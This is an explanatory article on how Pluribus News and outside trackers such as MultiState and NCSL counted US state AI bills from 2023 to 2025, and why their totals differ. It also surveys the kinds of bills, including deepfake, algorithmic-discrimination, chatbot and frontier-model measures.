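# Pluribus News and the Counting of State AI Bills, 2023 to 2025

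## What is Pluribus News, and what does a count of AI bills measure?

Pluribus News is an American online outlet that covers public policy in all 50 state legislatures. Reid Wilson, a political journalist who had worked at The Washington Post, The Hill and National Journal's The Hotline, founded it in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next three years, its reporters tracked the growing number of state bills on artificial intelligence and what those bills would do. Bill counts later became part of the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws. These counts are hard to interpret because two careful people counting AI bills in the same legislature in the same week can reach totals that differ by a factor of two.

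### The outlet and its readers

Newspapers had been pulling reporters out of state capitals for years, and Wilson thought people who work in and around legislatures would pay for the coverage that was disappearing. *Pluribus News Shines a Spotlight on All 50 Statehouses*, Peck's December 2022 profile in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, describes the market as Wilson saw it: legislators, about 12,000 legislative staff, 50,000 registered state lobbyists and some 40,000 people in corporate and government affairs. Revenue would come from advertising, paid newsletter subscriptions and events. Six full-time journalists, including Wilson, ran the site with help from freelancers who knew particular capitals. An advertisement in State Legislatures Magazine (2022) had offered news of state policy debates "before they happen", which is what such readers want. For example, a lobbyist whose client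 sells chatbots in all 50 states needs to know about a chatbot bill when the first state takes it up.

Austin Jenkins covers technology for Pluribus News, on a beat the site calls "Disruption". According to its *About Us* page, Jenkins had spent nearly two decades covering the Washington State legislature for a consortium of public radio stations. Wilson explained the beat to Peck in 2022, giving cryptocurrency, cannabis and banking as examples. AI was already among the topics ten months after the launch, when Tim Storey, chief executive of the National Conference of State Legislatures, interviewed Wilson for an NCSL podcast. In autumn 2024, the outlet's second-anniversary post listed "AI and big tech" first among that year's emerging trends.

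Most Pluribus articles go behind a paywall after the opening paragraphs, but the morning newsletter, Pluribus AM, can be read in full. Each news item in it ends with the name of the outlet that did the reporting, which is often not Pluribus. Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2025) credited the Oregonian when it reported on 30 June 2025 that 17 other states had banned bump stocks. The same edition credited Pluribus itself for the statement that almost half the states had adopted age-verification laws for adult websites. A number in the newsletter may therefore be a Pluribus tally or another newsroom's, and either newsroom may have taken it from a third party.

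Wilson at first owned the whole business through a company called CPR Media. Pluribus has since joined State Affairs, a company that buys statehouse news outlets and sells software for following legislation. The State Affairs announcement is undated, but the move most likely happened between autumn 2024 and 19 June 2026. The anniversary post of autumn 2024 does not mention it, and the 19 June edition of Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2026) calls an editor at State House News Service, whose coverage State Affairs also sells, "our colleague". Wilson stayed on, and State Affairs' *Pluribus News* profile gives the founder's new title as "GM, Enterprise News".

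Pluribus News has also changed its subscriptions. It now sells a "Pro" subscription for $2,250 a year that covers one state and includes bill monitoring, hearing schedules, searchable transcripts and real-time alerts. An "Enterprise" version with custom pricing offers the same for all 50 states. Legislators and their staff pay nothing. Customers use this software to follow the bills that matter to them. It is separate from the counts in Pluribus' journalism. The best-documented AI totals that Pluribus printed between 2023 and 2025 came from outside trackers (organisations or databases that identify, classify and count bills across legislatures).

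Some in the trade dislike the combination of newsroom and software company. Arizona Agenda's *The Bad News Billionaires*, published a month after State Affairs announced $70 million in funding in July 2026, argued that journalism aimed at corporate customers such as Walmart turns into market research. Arizona Agenda sells its own legislative tracking service. Its complaint concerns State Affairs as a whole and gives no example from Pluribus.

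### Why watch the number of similar bills?

Wilson's theory is that legislatures copy one another. *Reid Wilson* (2023), from the Midwestern office of the Council of State Governments (CSG Midwest), reports his prediction that whatever happens in Des Moines or Madison will happen in 25 other states the next year and become federal policy a few years later. In the version for national readers, the capitals are Sacramento, Albany and Austin, but the number of other states is still 25. The Pluribus News anniversary post acknowledges that interest groups on the left and right circulate "model" bills to friendly legislators. It says legislators also work across state lines to find ideas, and that this is why "similar topics pop up in legislatures around the same time".

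As precedents, Wilson told Peck that Bill Clinton's welfare reform began with four Republican governors in the Midwest and that the Affordable Care Act began in Massachusetts. Wilson also recalled bills on transgender rights and critical race theory reaching 20 to 30 states within a week of those subjects appearing on Fox News. That looks more like legislators reacting to the same coverage than learning from one another, but we can't distinguish the two by counting similar bills.

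The figure of 25 states is mostly salesmanship as a forecast. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first bans on chatbots providing therapy in 2025, and Pluribus News (2026) reported in June 2026 that lawmakers in Colorado, Maine and Tennessee had approved similar bans. The later states were probably copying the earlier ones, and the increase from three states to six was quick for legislation, but six is far fewer than 25.

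The number of states with bills on a subject is better evidence of copying than the total number of bills, because ten bills in one legislature may be the work of a single member. Pluribus sometimes gives both numbers. Its newsletter of 19 June 2026 reported that lawmakers in 13 states had passed at least 16 bills that year to restrict nitrous oxide cartridges.

### One bill, from pre-filing to the governor

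A state representative who wants to stop companies from passing off AI systems as licensed therapists might submit a bill in December, a month before the session opens. Many states allow this, which is called pre-filing. The bill already has a number and is public, so a tracker can count it. A tracker that waits for formal introduction will not count it until January, so the two may assign the bill to different calendar years.

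In January the House introduces the bill and sends it to a committee. The committee may hold a hearing, amend the text and vote it onward, or it may do nothing, which is common. A count of bills filed still includes a bill that the committee ignores. A May report of how many AI bills states are "considering" may therefore include many that no longer have any chance of passing.

Amendments can also change what a bill is about. If a committee adds an AI clause to a bill on professional licensing, a search in April will find the bill even though a search in January missed it. The total for a session can therefore grow after the deadline for new bills.

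Once the committee approves the therapy bill, the full House votes on it, and the Senate then goes through much the same steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. News reports cover bills at every stage. Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2025) reported on 17 June 2025 that a real bill of this kind, with fines of up to $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones, was advancing in the New Jersey Assembly. A year later the newsletter reported that Pennsylvania's House had approved a bill requiring companies to disclose AI-generated imagery in advertising. When these reports appeared, a count of filed bills would have included both bills, but a count of laws would have included neither.

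Both chambers have to agree on the same text before the bill goes to the governor, whose signature makes it law. In most states the bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing for a set number of days, and legislators can override a veto. A bill that becomes law by any of these routes is enacted, while "passed" means only that the legislature approved it. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, vetoed an affordable housing bill in 2025, so at that point it had passed but had not been enacted. The newsletter's items on nitrous oxide and on AI therapy in 2026 both describe what lawmakers passed or approved, so a reader who wants the number of new laws has to find out what the governors did.

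A short news item can also report both bills filed and laws enacted. In a news summary credited to Pluribus, LexisNexis reported that two weeks into a new year, legislators in Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio had filed bills on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug benefits for insurers and employers. In the next sentence, it reported that states had enacted 44 laws on the subject the year before. The summary distinguishes the bills from the laws, but a hurried reader could easily mistake 44 for the number of bills.

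Now suppose the Senate runs out of time on the therapy bill. Many legislatures work in two-year sessions, and a bill still pending at the end of the first year can stay alive in the second as a carryover bill. A tracker that counts live bills includes it in the second year's total, while one that counts only new filings does not. Anyone who adds the two annual totals of live bills counts it twice.

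The legislative calendar affects even a tracker that counts only new filings. In its funding announcement, State Affairs (2026) said that state legislatures introduced more than 135,500 bills of all kinds in 2025, up roughly 55% from 87,500 in 2024, and that volume had "surged". But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and where bills carry over, legislators have less to file in the second year. Some of the rise is probably due to comparing an even year with an odd one, and a comparison of AI bills in 2024 and 2025 has the same problem.

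State Affairs also advertises "200,000+ bills tracked per session" across the states and Congress. Both of the company's figures can be right if a session means two years, since the state totals for 2024 and 2025 alone come to 223,000. But the company has no reason to prefer the smaller figure, because it sells help to people who face more bills than they can read.

### Ten filings, three totals

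A count of AI bills depends on timing and on how the tracker decides what is a single bill and which bills are about AI.

Sponsors often file the same text in both chambers so that each can start work on it. A tracker may count these companion bills as two bills or as one proposal. Bills in a package have different texts and would not be merged, but some may not be about AI. Pluribus News described a Michigan package on teenagers' use of AI and social media that was on its way to the full Senate. Under one of the bills, minors would need a parent's consent to get addictive feeds, while others would strengthen data privacy. Whoever counts the bills has to decide whether each privacy bill is AI-related.

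Trackers also choose whether to count resolutions, which legislatures use to express an opinion, honour somebody or set up a study committee. Most resolutions have no force as law, but some trackers include them because a study committee is often the first sign of legislation to come.

The count also depends on how a tracker searches for bills. The easiest way is to look for the words "artificial intelligence" in the text. This will catch a budget of several hundred pages that funds an AI research centre, but miss a bill that regulates the same technology under the name "automated decision systems". A tracker can remove irrelevant bills by reading every result. Finding the missed bills takes a longer list of search terms, which also brings in more irrelevant bills to read and discard.

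Suppose three trackers count the same ten filings in an invented state, in the second year of its two-year session. Tracker A counts every live document that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Tracker B reads the texts and counts new bills that are mainly about AI, whatever words they use. Tracker C follows B's rules but counts each set of companion bills as one.

| Filing | Tracker A | Tracker B | Tracker C |
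|---|---|---|---|
| 1. House bill banning AI therapists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Senate companion to no. 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. House bill on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person) in election advertising | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Senate companion to no. 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Senate bill on "automated decision systems" in hiring | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. House bill on sexual deepfakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
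| 7. House bill on AI in classrooms, carried over from last year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Senate bill on chatbot disclosure, carried over from last year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Resolution creating a study committee on AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. State budget, with one line for an AI research centre | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 4 |

All three trackers counted correctly. A lobbyist who must not miss anything would want A's list, though it leaves out the hiring bill, which might cost an employer more than all the others. C's total is the closest to the number of new ideas before the legislature. A writer who compares B's figure for one year with A's for the next will report that AI bills rose by 50%, even if legislators filed exactly the same mix of documents in both years.

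The choice also changes how productive the legislature appears. If no. 3, the House bill on election deepfakes, is the only bill on the list to become law, the share enacted is 11% on A's count, 17% on B's and 25% on C's. B's list also includes no. 4 as a failed bill, even though its full text became law as no. 3.

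## How many AI bills did Pluribus News report, and who counted them?

Pluribus News printed at least five national totals of AI bills between the start of 2024 and May 2025, all from outside trackers. Four came from MultiState, a government affairs firm that monitors legislation for hundreds of clients. The other came from NCSL, the bipartisan organisation that serves state legislators and their staff. The totals range from 170 to 1,000, mostly because some were counted in January and others as late as May, rather than because of growth from year to year.

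### From two "first" states to 1,000 bills

In spring 2023 Pluribus News was still naming individual states. Its 16 May newsletter reported that lawmakers in California and Connecticut were "the first to consider regulations for artificial intelligence programs and products". The California bill covered private companies' use of AI decision-making tools, and the Connecticut bill, which the state Senate had passed, covered government use. In the same item, an unnamed "smart Friend of Pluribus" thought ChatGPT had arrived too late to drive that year's sessions but predicted that every state would consider AI legislation the next year.

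Pluribus's use of "first" was too strong. By mid-April 2023, legislators in 33 states had introduced 144 measures containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to LexisNexis' *AI Decision Making Poses Unique Challenge for State Legislators, Regulators* (2023). About 30 of them dealt substantially with AI governance or ethics, and only four of those were from California. Route Fifty (2023) reported in October that NCSL's analysis for 2023 had found AI bills in at least 24 states and the District of Columbia. Pluribus may have meant the two states whose bills had advanced furthest.

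At the end of 2023, Pluribus News expected proposals to come "fast and furious" in 2024 (*How states responded to AI in 2023*, 2023). The outlet published the first national total around January 2024, in *Hundreds of AI bills introduced in states*. Max Rieper of MultiState said the firm was tracking 170 bills in 18 states, fewer than the "hundreds" in the headline. Legislators had pre-filed these bills or were carrying them over from 2023. Early in the 2024 sessions, the outlet's *6 AI bills to watch* instead used NCSL's count of nearly 250 bills in 42 states.

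Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in ‘24* (2024) reported that MultiState had counted nearly 650 AI bills by about June 2024. That October, its *AI legislation drive in states will accelerate in ‘25* (2024) reviewed the year but gave no national total of bills. It reported that more than 30 states had adopted AI-related laws or resolutions, without naming a tracker for that figure.

In January 2025, Pluribus News' *5 ways states want to regulate AI in ‘25* (2025) reported more than 300 AI bills across 36 states, citing MultiState as the source in its second sentence. MultiState's mid-January update, *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025), has the exact figure, 304. On 21 January, the Transparency Coalition's *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025) summarised the Pluribus article. The coalition is a Seattle nonprofit that drafts AI legislation,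 and the article had quoted its chairman. The summary said that Austin Jenkins had reported the total but did not name MultiState, so a reader would naturally credit the count to Jenkins or to Pluribus.

Pluribus News headlined its 12 May 2025 newsletter "Let 1,000 AI bills bloom" and again credited MultiState for the count. MultiState's exact count that week was 1,009, according to its *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025).

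| Date | AI bills | States | Source | Point in the legislative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | No total | 2 named as "first" | Pluribus News, no tracker named | Late in most sessions |
| About January 2024 | 170 | 18 | Pluribus News, citing MultiState | Pre-filed and carryover bills only |
| Early 2024 | Nearly 250 | 42 | Pluribus News, citing NCSL | Sessions under way |
| About June 2024 | Nearly 650 | 45 | Pluribus News, citing MultiState | Most sessions over |
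| 21 January 2025 | More than 300 | 36 | Pluribus News, citing MultiState | First weeks of the sessions |
| 12 May 2025 | 1,000 | 50 | Pluribus News, citing MultiState | Most filing finished |

Pluribus News may have counted some kinds of bill itself. Its article *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, which is undated but appeared after July 2025, opens by reporting that lawmakers had filed or pre-filed more than a dozen bills on chatbots. The article does not credit anyone for that number. A reporter could count a dozen bills in an afternoon, but the missing credit is only weak evidence that Pluribus did the counting.

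### Did every state take up AI in 2024?

MultiState's running tally, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, counts 45 states with AI bills in 2024. Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so only 46 legislatures met in regular session that year. If none of those four states is among MultiState's 45, all but one of the 46 had AI bills, and the friend of Pluribus was wrong about only one state.

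The prediction came fully true in 2025. MultiState found AI bills in all 50 states, as did NCSL, which also found them in Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., according to Governing.

The prediction was easier than it looks, though, because a single bill is enough to put a state on the list, even if the bill only sets up a study committee. A month before the prediction appeared, LexisNexis had already found the phrase "artificial intelligence" in bills from 33 states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy, uses a stricter test. It counts only bills likely to affect private companies, and in 2025 it still found none in eight states.

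### Why 170 to 1,000 is not sixfold growth

The sixfold increase from Pluribus' January 2024 count of 170 AI bills to its May 2025 count of 1,000 partly reflects when the bills were counted. The 170 were only the bills that legislators had pre-filed or carried over, when most sessions had barely begun, while the 1,000 had accumulated over more than four months of filing.

MultiState's count rose from 170 in January 2024 to 304 in mid-January 2025, a factor of 1.8, and then to 1,009 by mid-May, a factor of 3.3. Together these account for the sixfold rise, but the larger factor only reflects the progress of the 2025 legislative season. The 1.8 is a rough measure of growth between years, because the 170 included bills carried over from 2023, while most states began a new two-year session in 2025 and had no bills to carry over.

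MultiState had counted 835 bills in 48 states by March (*The AI Balancing Act*, 2025) and 1,136 by 21 November (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Its total for 2025 is now 1,208, so its mid-January figure included only a quarter of the year's bills.

A series that mixes dates like this can also fall. Between about June 2024 and January 2025, the totals in Pluribus dropped from nearly 650 bills to just over 300, and from 45 states to 36, because the count had started again from zero. The same thing happened a year later, when LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) found just over 150 bills in 19 states on 13 January. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that NCSL's tracker had more than 800 bills in 44 states and D.C. by 20 March.

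Full-year totals from one tracker are a much better guide. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, so the number more than tripled in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025. Chelsea Canada, who works on technology policy at NCSL, put the 2025 total at over 1,000, more than twice the 2024 number, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025). The doubling is fairly solid because two organisations with separate lists found similar ratios.

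Some of the doubling still comes from comparing an even-numbered year with an odd-numbered one. Texas, which the Consumer Federation of America (2025) lists among the five states with the most AI bills in 2025, had no regular session in 2024.

MultiState's 2024 total has also changed. Pluribus reported it as "nearly 650" in mid-2024, and MultiState wrote "nearly 700" the following January but now gives 635. A count of introduced bills should not shrink, so MultiState has presumably reclassified some bills or removed carryovers. The 2025 increase would be about 70% measured from 700, rather than 90% from 635.

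### Three counts from the first weeks of 2024

BSA, a trade group for business software companies, published its own count at about the time Pluribus was reporting MultiState's figure of 170 and NCSL's of nearly 250. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* gives BSA's total as 407 bills in more than 40 states by 7 February 2024. That is well over twice MultiState's number and about 60% more than NCSL's.

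The three counts may be more consistent than they seem. BSA found that legislators had introduced 211 AI bills in January and were adding about 50 a week. Subtracting the January bills and one week's additions from 407 leaves roughly 150, which must date from before the new year. These are probably mostly the same bills as the 170 that MultiState counted as pre-filed or carried over. The other 260 or so of the 407, filed since 1 January, come close to NCSL's nearly 250, which would make sense if NCSL listed only newly introduced bills. But the Pluribus article with NCSL's figure is undated, and a two-week difference would change the count by about 100, so the match could be a coincidence.

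BSA had also counted bills at the same point in 2023, when it found 67. Comparing February with February does give a sixfold rise, but it somewhat overstates the growth, because the early 2024 count included bills carried over from 2023, while the early 2023 count mostly had no such bills. Counting only the 260 or so bills filed since 1 January reduces the rise to about fourfold. The true figure is probably a little higher, since some of the older bills were new ones that legislators had pre-filed.

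The February total continued to circulate long after it was out of date. In mid-October, Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) reported that legislators had introduced "at least 407" AI bills that year. That was correct as a minimum, but MultiState had been tracking nearly 650 since about June.

### Why the trackers disagreed about 2025

On 14 May 2025, two days after the Pluribus newsletter gave the figure of 1,000 bills, NCSL (2025) announced that at least 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced about 550 AI bills. MultiState counted 1,009 in all 50 states that same week.

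Delay explains more of the May gap between the two counts than MultiState's broader definition does. The gap had mostly closed by the end of the year, when NCSL had 1,033 bills and MultiState 1,208. After mid-May, MultiState's list grew by about 200 bills and NCSL's by about 480. New filings can't account for NCSL's 480 if they added only 200 to a broader list. NCSL was most likely catching up on bills from earlier in the year, or its press office had used an old number in May. Readers who compared the two figures in May could not have known this.

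MultiState's count remained higher than the Future of Privacy Forum's because the two organisations were counting different things. The forum's report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), covers 210 bills in 42 states. Tatiana Rice, one of its authors, had told Pluribus in January that AI legislation was entering 2025 with "even greater momentum", but the forum's count for the year to October was smaller than the 304 bills MultiState had counted by the third week of January.

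MultiState builds its list from what its clients ask it to follow. Each client cares about AI for its own reasons, so the firm sorts bills into dozens of subtopics and then adds them all together. The result takes in:

- bills on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or audio
- task forces and committees to study AI
- "right to compute" bills and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under lighter rules
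- budget items that pay for AI investment or education
- bills on related technologies such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition

Gluck and colleagues instead count bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. They leave out bills and resolutions that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal law, and bills focused on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment or public education. They include bills about government agencies' own use of AI if the bills are likely to create requirements for companies that sell to those agencies.

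For example, Arizona amended its child exploitation laws in 2025 to cover deepfakes. MultiState listed this among the week's AI legislation, but the forum's rule excludes it as an update to criminal law. Both organizations count an Illinois law restricting therapists' use of AI. The forum's rule is unclear in places. Its introduction lists bills that set up task forces among those it leaves out, yet task forces make up 7.5% of its breakdown by category. The forum presumably kept the ones with some bearing on industry.

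MultiState's total for 2025 is almost six times the forum's, so switching trackers within a single year changes the count about as much as going from Pluribus' January 2024 figure to its May 2025 figure. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, had one of the lower counts. PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025) reports that Brookings found 260 measures in the first six months of 2025. MultiState had counted more than 1,000 by mid-May.

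The supplement by Gluck and colleagues comes closer than the 210 or the 1,208 to showing how many of these bills would impose duties on a company. They went through NCSL's list of 1,033 bills and classed 295 as setting obligations for industry and 685 as setting none. The supplement does not account for the other 53. Of the 980 bills they classed, 30% set obligations.

Even that number depends on which list of bills is sorted. About three quarters of the forum's 210 bills, or some 160, set obligations for industry. That is a little over half of what the same authors found on NCSL's list. The forum's exclusions probably explain most of the difference, since an excluded housing bill can still regulate companies, for instance by banning software that landlords use to set rents.

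## What kinds of AI bills did Pluribus News describe?

Pluribus News sorted AI bills afresh for each article and seems never to have settled on fixed categories. Early in 2024, Pluribus News picked out six kinds of bill as the year's "biggest trending topics". The article's opening distinguishes bills on government or educational uses of AI from bills on private companies' use, and broad regulation from narrow measures on subjects such as deepfakes. In January 2025, Pluribus News listed five "approaches" instead:

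- comprehensive regulation, meaning one long bill on many uses of AI
- high-risk decision-making, meaning rules against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment by an automated system) in areas such as housing, jobs and health care
- duty of care and liability, which would make AI companies answer for harm under product liability law
- AI safety
- transparency and disclosure, such as labels on AI-generated content

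These groups overlap because some describe a subject and others a legal method. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, has proposals in three of them. The liability group includes Bores's plan to make developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable AI models) pay for any harm, and the safety group includes a plan to regulate the same models. The transparency group includes a bill Bores is preparing to require a universal watermark on authentic content. Government use of AI, which the 2024 article mentioned first, has no group of its own.

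"AI safety" is the most loosely defined of the five categories. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, sexual and election deepfakes, companion chatbots (which simulate a friend or partner) and the fear that frontier models could enable biological or nuclear attacks. The Transparency Coalition's same-day summary mentioned only child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, so a reader of the summary alone would think Pluribus had left out frontier models. The summary also moved liability, the approach the coalition promotes, from third on the list to first.

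The list changed again a year later, when *6 tech policy trends to watch in ‘26* (Jenkins, 2026) placed companion chatbots beside data portability, which is not specifically an AI subject. A few days earlier, *States move to curb AI-driven ‘surveillance pricing’* (Jenkins, 2026) had reported bills in more than a dozen states on using personal data to set individual prices, and treated rent-setting algorithms as "a separate category". Sorting bills this way suits readers who want to know what is new, but the categories did not last long enough for anyone to use the articles to follow one from 2023 to 2025.

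### Government use

Bills on government use of AI set conditions that public bodies must meet. The Connecticut bill that Pluribus News reported in May 2023 became law that year and is apparently still in force. As IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* explains, one state office writes guidance to help agencies avoid unlawful discrimination and carry out informal impact assessments. The Department of Administrative Services is responsible for formal assessments of their AI systems.

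Montana and New York have gone further. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) describes a Montana law, signed in 2025, that limits how state and local government may use AI. Agencies must disclose their AI systems, and a person in a responsible position must review certain decisions. New York has expanded its law on automated decision-making in government, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

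Pluribus does not seem to have published a count of bills on government use of AI, although these are the largest group in one of the full datasets.

### Deepfakes in elections and sexual images

Pluribus' most solid figures are for deepfakes, but they count states with laws, not bills. Around April 2025, Pluribus News' *Deepfake legislation gains momentum as lawmakers seek to curb AI misuse* reported that 23 states, most recently Kentucky and South Dakota, had laws on election deepfakes. New Jersey had just become the 33rd state with a law on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

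The election figure came from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that drafts model deepfake bills and supports their passage. The group has an interest in showing momentum, but anyone can check a list of enacted laws. The figure also shows how loose earlier counts were. In January, Pluribus reported that "at least 19" states had election deepfake laws. If two new states brought the total to 23, there were 21 before, so the January figure was probably a cautious minimum or came from a different list.

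Most election deepfake laws require a disclosure that the content is synthetic, and some ban such content for a period before the vote. The laws on sexual deepfakes generally make it a crime to distribute the images without permission and let victims sue. New Jersey's law dates from April 2025. The federal Take It Down Act, which was still a bill when the article appeared, makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

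Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that the federal law had taken effect in May. By then 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to NCSL. Maryland, where Pluribus had described a bill as advancing in 2025, now bans political deepfakes year-round. Courts have permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on free-speech grounds, so a count of laws enacted includes at least two that no one can enforce. The California law was most likely among the election deepfake measures Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024.

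Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, studied 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most concerned political or sexually explicit content, which supports the outlet's choice of these two kinds of deepfake.

### Algorithmic discrimination

The most influential bill of this kind came from Connecticut, where the 2023 legislation had also set up an AI task force. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Vision* describes the state's 2024 bill, SB 2, as the product of months of work by that task force. Pluribus News' *Catch up quick* summarised a draft by Senator James Maroney that February. Under the draft, a company using a high-risk AI system would have to adopt a risk management policy and check for discrimination every year. When it used AI to make an important decision about someone's job, housing or health care,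 it would have to notify the person and explain how the system worked. If the system turned out to discriminate, the company would have 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

Connecticut's bill failed, but it inspired Colorado's SB 24-205, which became law in 2024. The law required both developers of high-risk systems and companies using them to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. In October 2024, Pluribus News reported that legislators in a multistate working group thought as many as a dozen states might use it as a model in 2025.

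That forecast was reasonable as a count of bills. In January 2025 Pluribus named five states with new algorithmic discrimination bills: Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York and Virginia. Dawson and colleagues named four others, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland, whose bills closely followed Colorado's. That makes nine states, though Pluribus did not establish that all five of its bills were copies. The forecast did badly as a count of laws. The Georgia, Iowa and Maryland bills died in committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee that August. Pluribus News reported the same month that Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado was planning to reintroduce a bill against AI discrimination.

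Colorado's 2024 law, which other states copied, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the 2024 law would have taken effect. The replacement drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It mostly covers transparency, documentation and consumer rights where an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

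Miller (2025) reported in October 2025 that legislators elsewhere were already moving from broad bills on "high-risk" systems to narrower ones, with companion chatbots a primary target.

### Chatbots

Pluribus News reported "more than a dozen" chatbot bills in an article from about 12 January 2026, when the newsletter summarised it. Pluribus named eight states with new bills: California, Florida, Michigan, Missouri, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Washington. The figure describes the start of the 2026 sessions, so it does not belong in a total for 2025.

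A month later, on 13 February, Pluribus News reported that the number had grown to at least 58 bills in 29 states. Much of this growth occurred because most legislatures had only just opened in January. The February count was also narrower, covering companion chatbots and their interactions with minors, while the January count covered chatbots in general, including those that pose as therapists. Counting the same kind of bill both times would probably have shown an even larger rise.

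Other trackers got quite different results:

| Source | Chatbot bills | States | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus News | More than a dozen | At least 8 | About 12 January 2026 |
| Pluribus News (companion chatbots and minors) | At least 58 | 29 | 13 February 2026 |
| MLex | More than 100 | At least 35 | 13 February 2026 |
| Baker Botts | 78 | 27 | First weeks of 2026 |

The MLex count comes from Miller's *US state legislatures have common target this year* (2026), and the last row comes from Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). MLex and Pluribus published on the same day, so timing is unlikely to explain why one total was nearly twice the other. MLex counted chatbot bills in general, and in a new category, a tracker's definition can affect the total more than a month of new filings does.

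New York and California passed the first laws in 2025. Enough Is Enough's *EIE Urges States To Enact AI Chatbot Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) explains that New York's law requires companion chatbots to direct users who talk about self-harm to mental health resources and to warn users that they are not communicating with a real person. In California, tech groups preferred SB 243, which lets people sue over harm from companion chatbots, to the more sweeping AB 1064, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025), a digest of Pluribus' reporting. Newsom chose SB 243, which requires safeguards without banning companion chatbots for children. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Rogers (2026).

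The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) put the year's total at around 100 chatbot bills, 16 of which had become law. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* called chatbots the top category of state AI legislation for 2026 and compared the chatbot bills with the earlier deepfake bills.

### Frontier models

Bills on frontier models apply to a handful of companies and aim to prevent rare but very large disasters. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing and shut-off switches for the most powerful models.

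In August 2025, Pluribus reported that legislators in Massachusetts, New York and California were working on bills to stop frontier models from causing mass casualties. California and New York both enacted laws by the end of the year. Orrick's list, updated early in 2026, described New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it would read after amendments that the legislature was widely expected to pass.

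In mid-February 2026, Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) reported that bills in at least four states, Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, addressed both catastrophic risk and harm to children. Utah's bill would require large frontier developers that run certain chatbots to write, publish and follow a child protection plan. A House committee approved it unanimously, but JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported on 16 February that the bill still needed a final House vote. The White House had objected to it.

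Sponsors may have combined child safety with protection from hypothetical catastrophes because child safety has wider support among legislators. Combining the two makes the bills harder to count, because the same four bills belong in tallies of both frontier bills and child safety bills.

### Declaring that AI is not sentient

In October 2025, Pluribus News reported that legislators in four states had filed bills that year to declare AI systems "nonsentient". The latest was Ohio's HB 469, by Representative Thad Claggett. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would also deny AI systems legal personhood and prohibit them from marrying, owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. AI systems could not be held liable for harm, so responsibility would stay with people and companies. LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*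 (2025) shows the bill in a House committee, where it was still pending in spring 2026.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that opposes such bills, gives a larger number because it covers a longer period and uses a wider definition. It finds bills in twelve states since 2022 and includes those that only ban AI personhood. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

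### How the categories compare with full datasets

Two datasets for 2025 show how common these kinds of bills were. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, uses preliminary data to sort the more than 1,000 bills on NCSL's list by theme. Dawson and colleagues sort the 260 measures that Brookings had found by 27 June 2025.

| University of Florida theme | Bills | Brookings theme | Bills |
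|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector governance | 223 | Nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 53 |
| Consumer protection | 113 | Elections | 33 |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 | Generative AI transparency | 31 |
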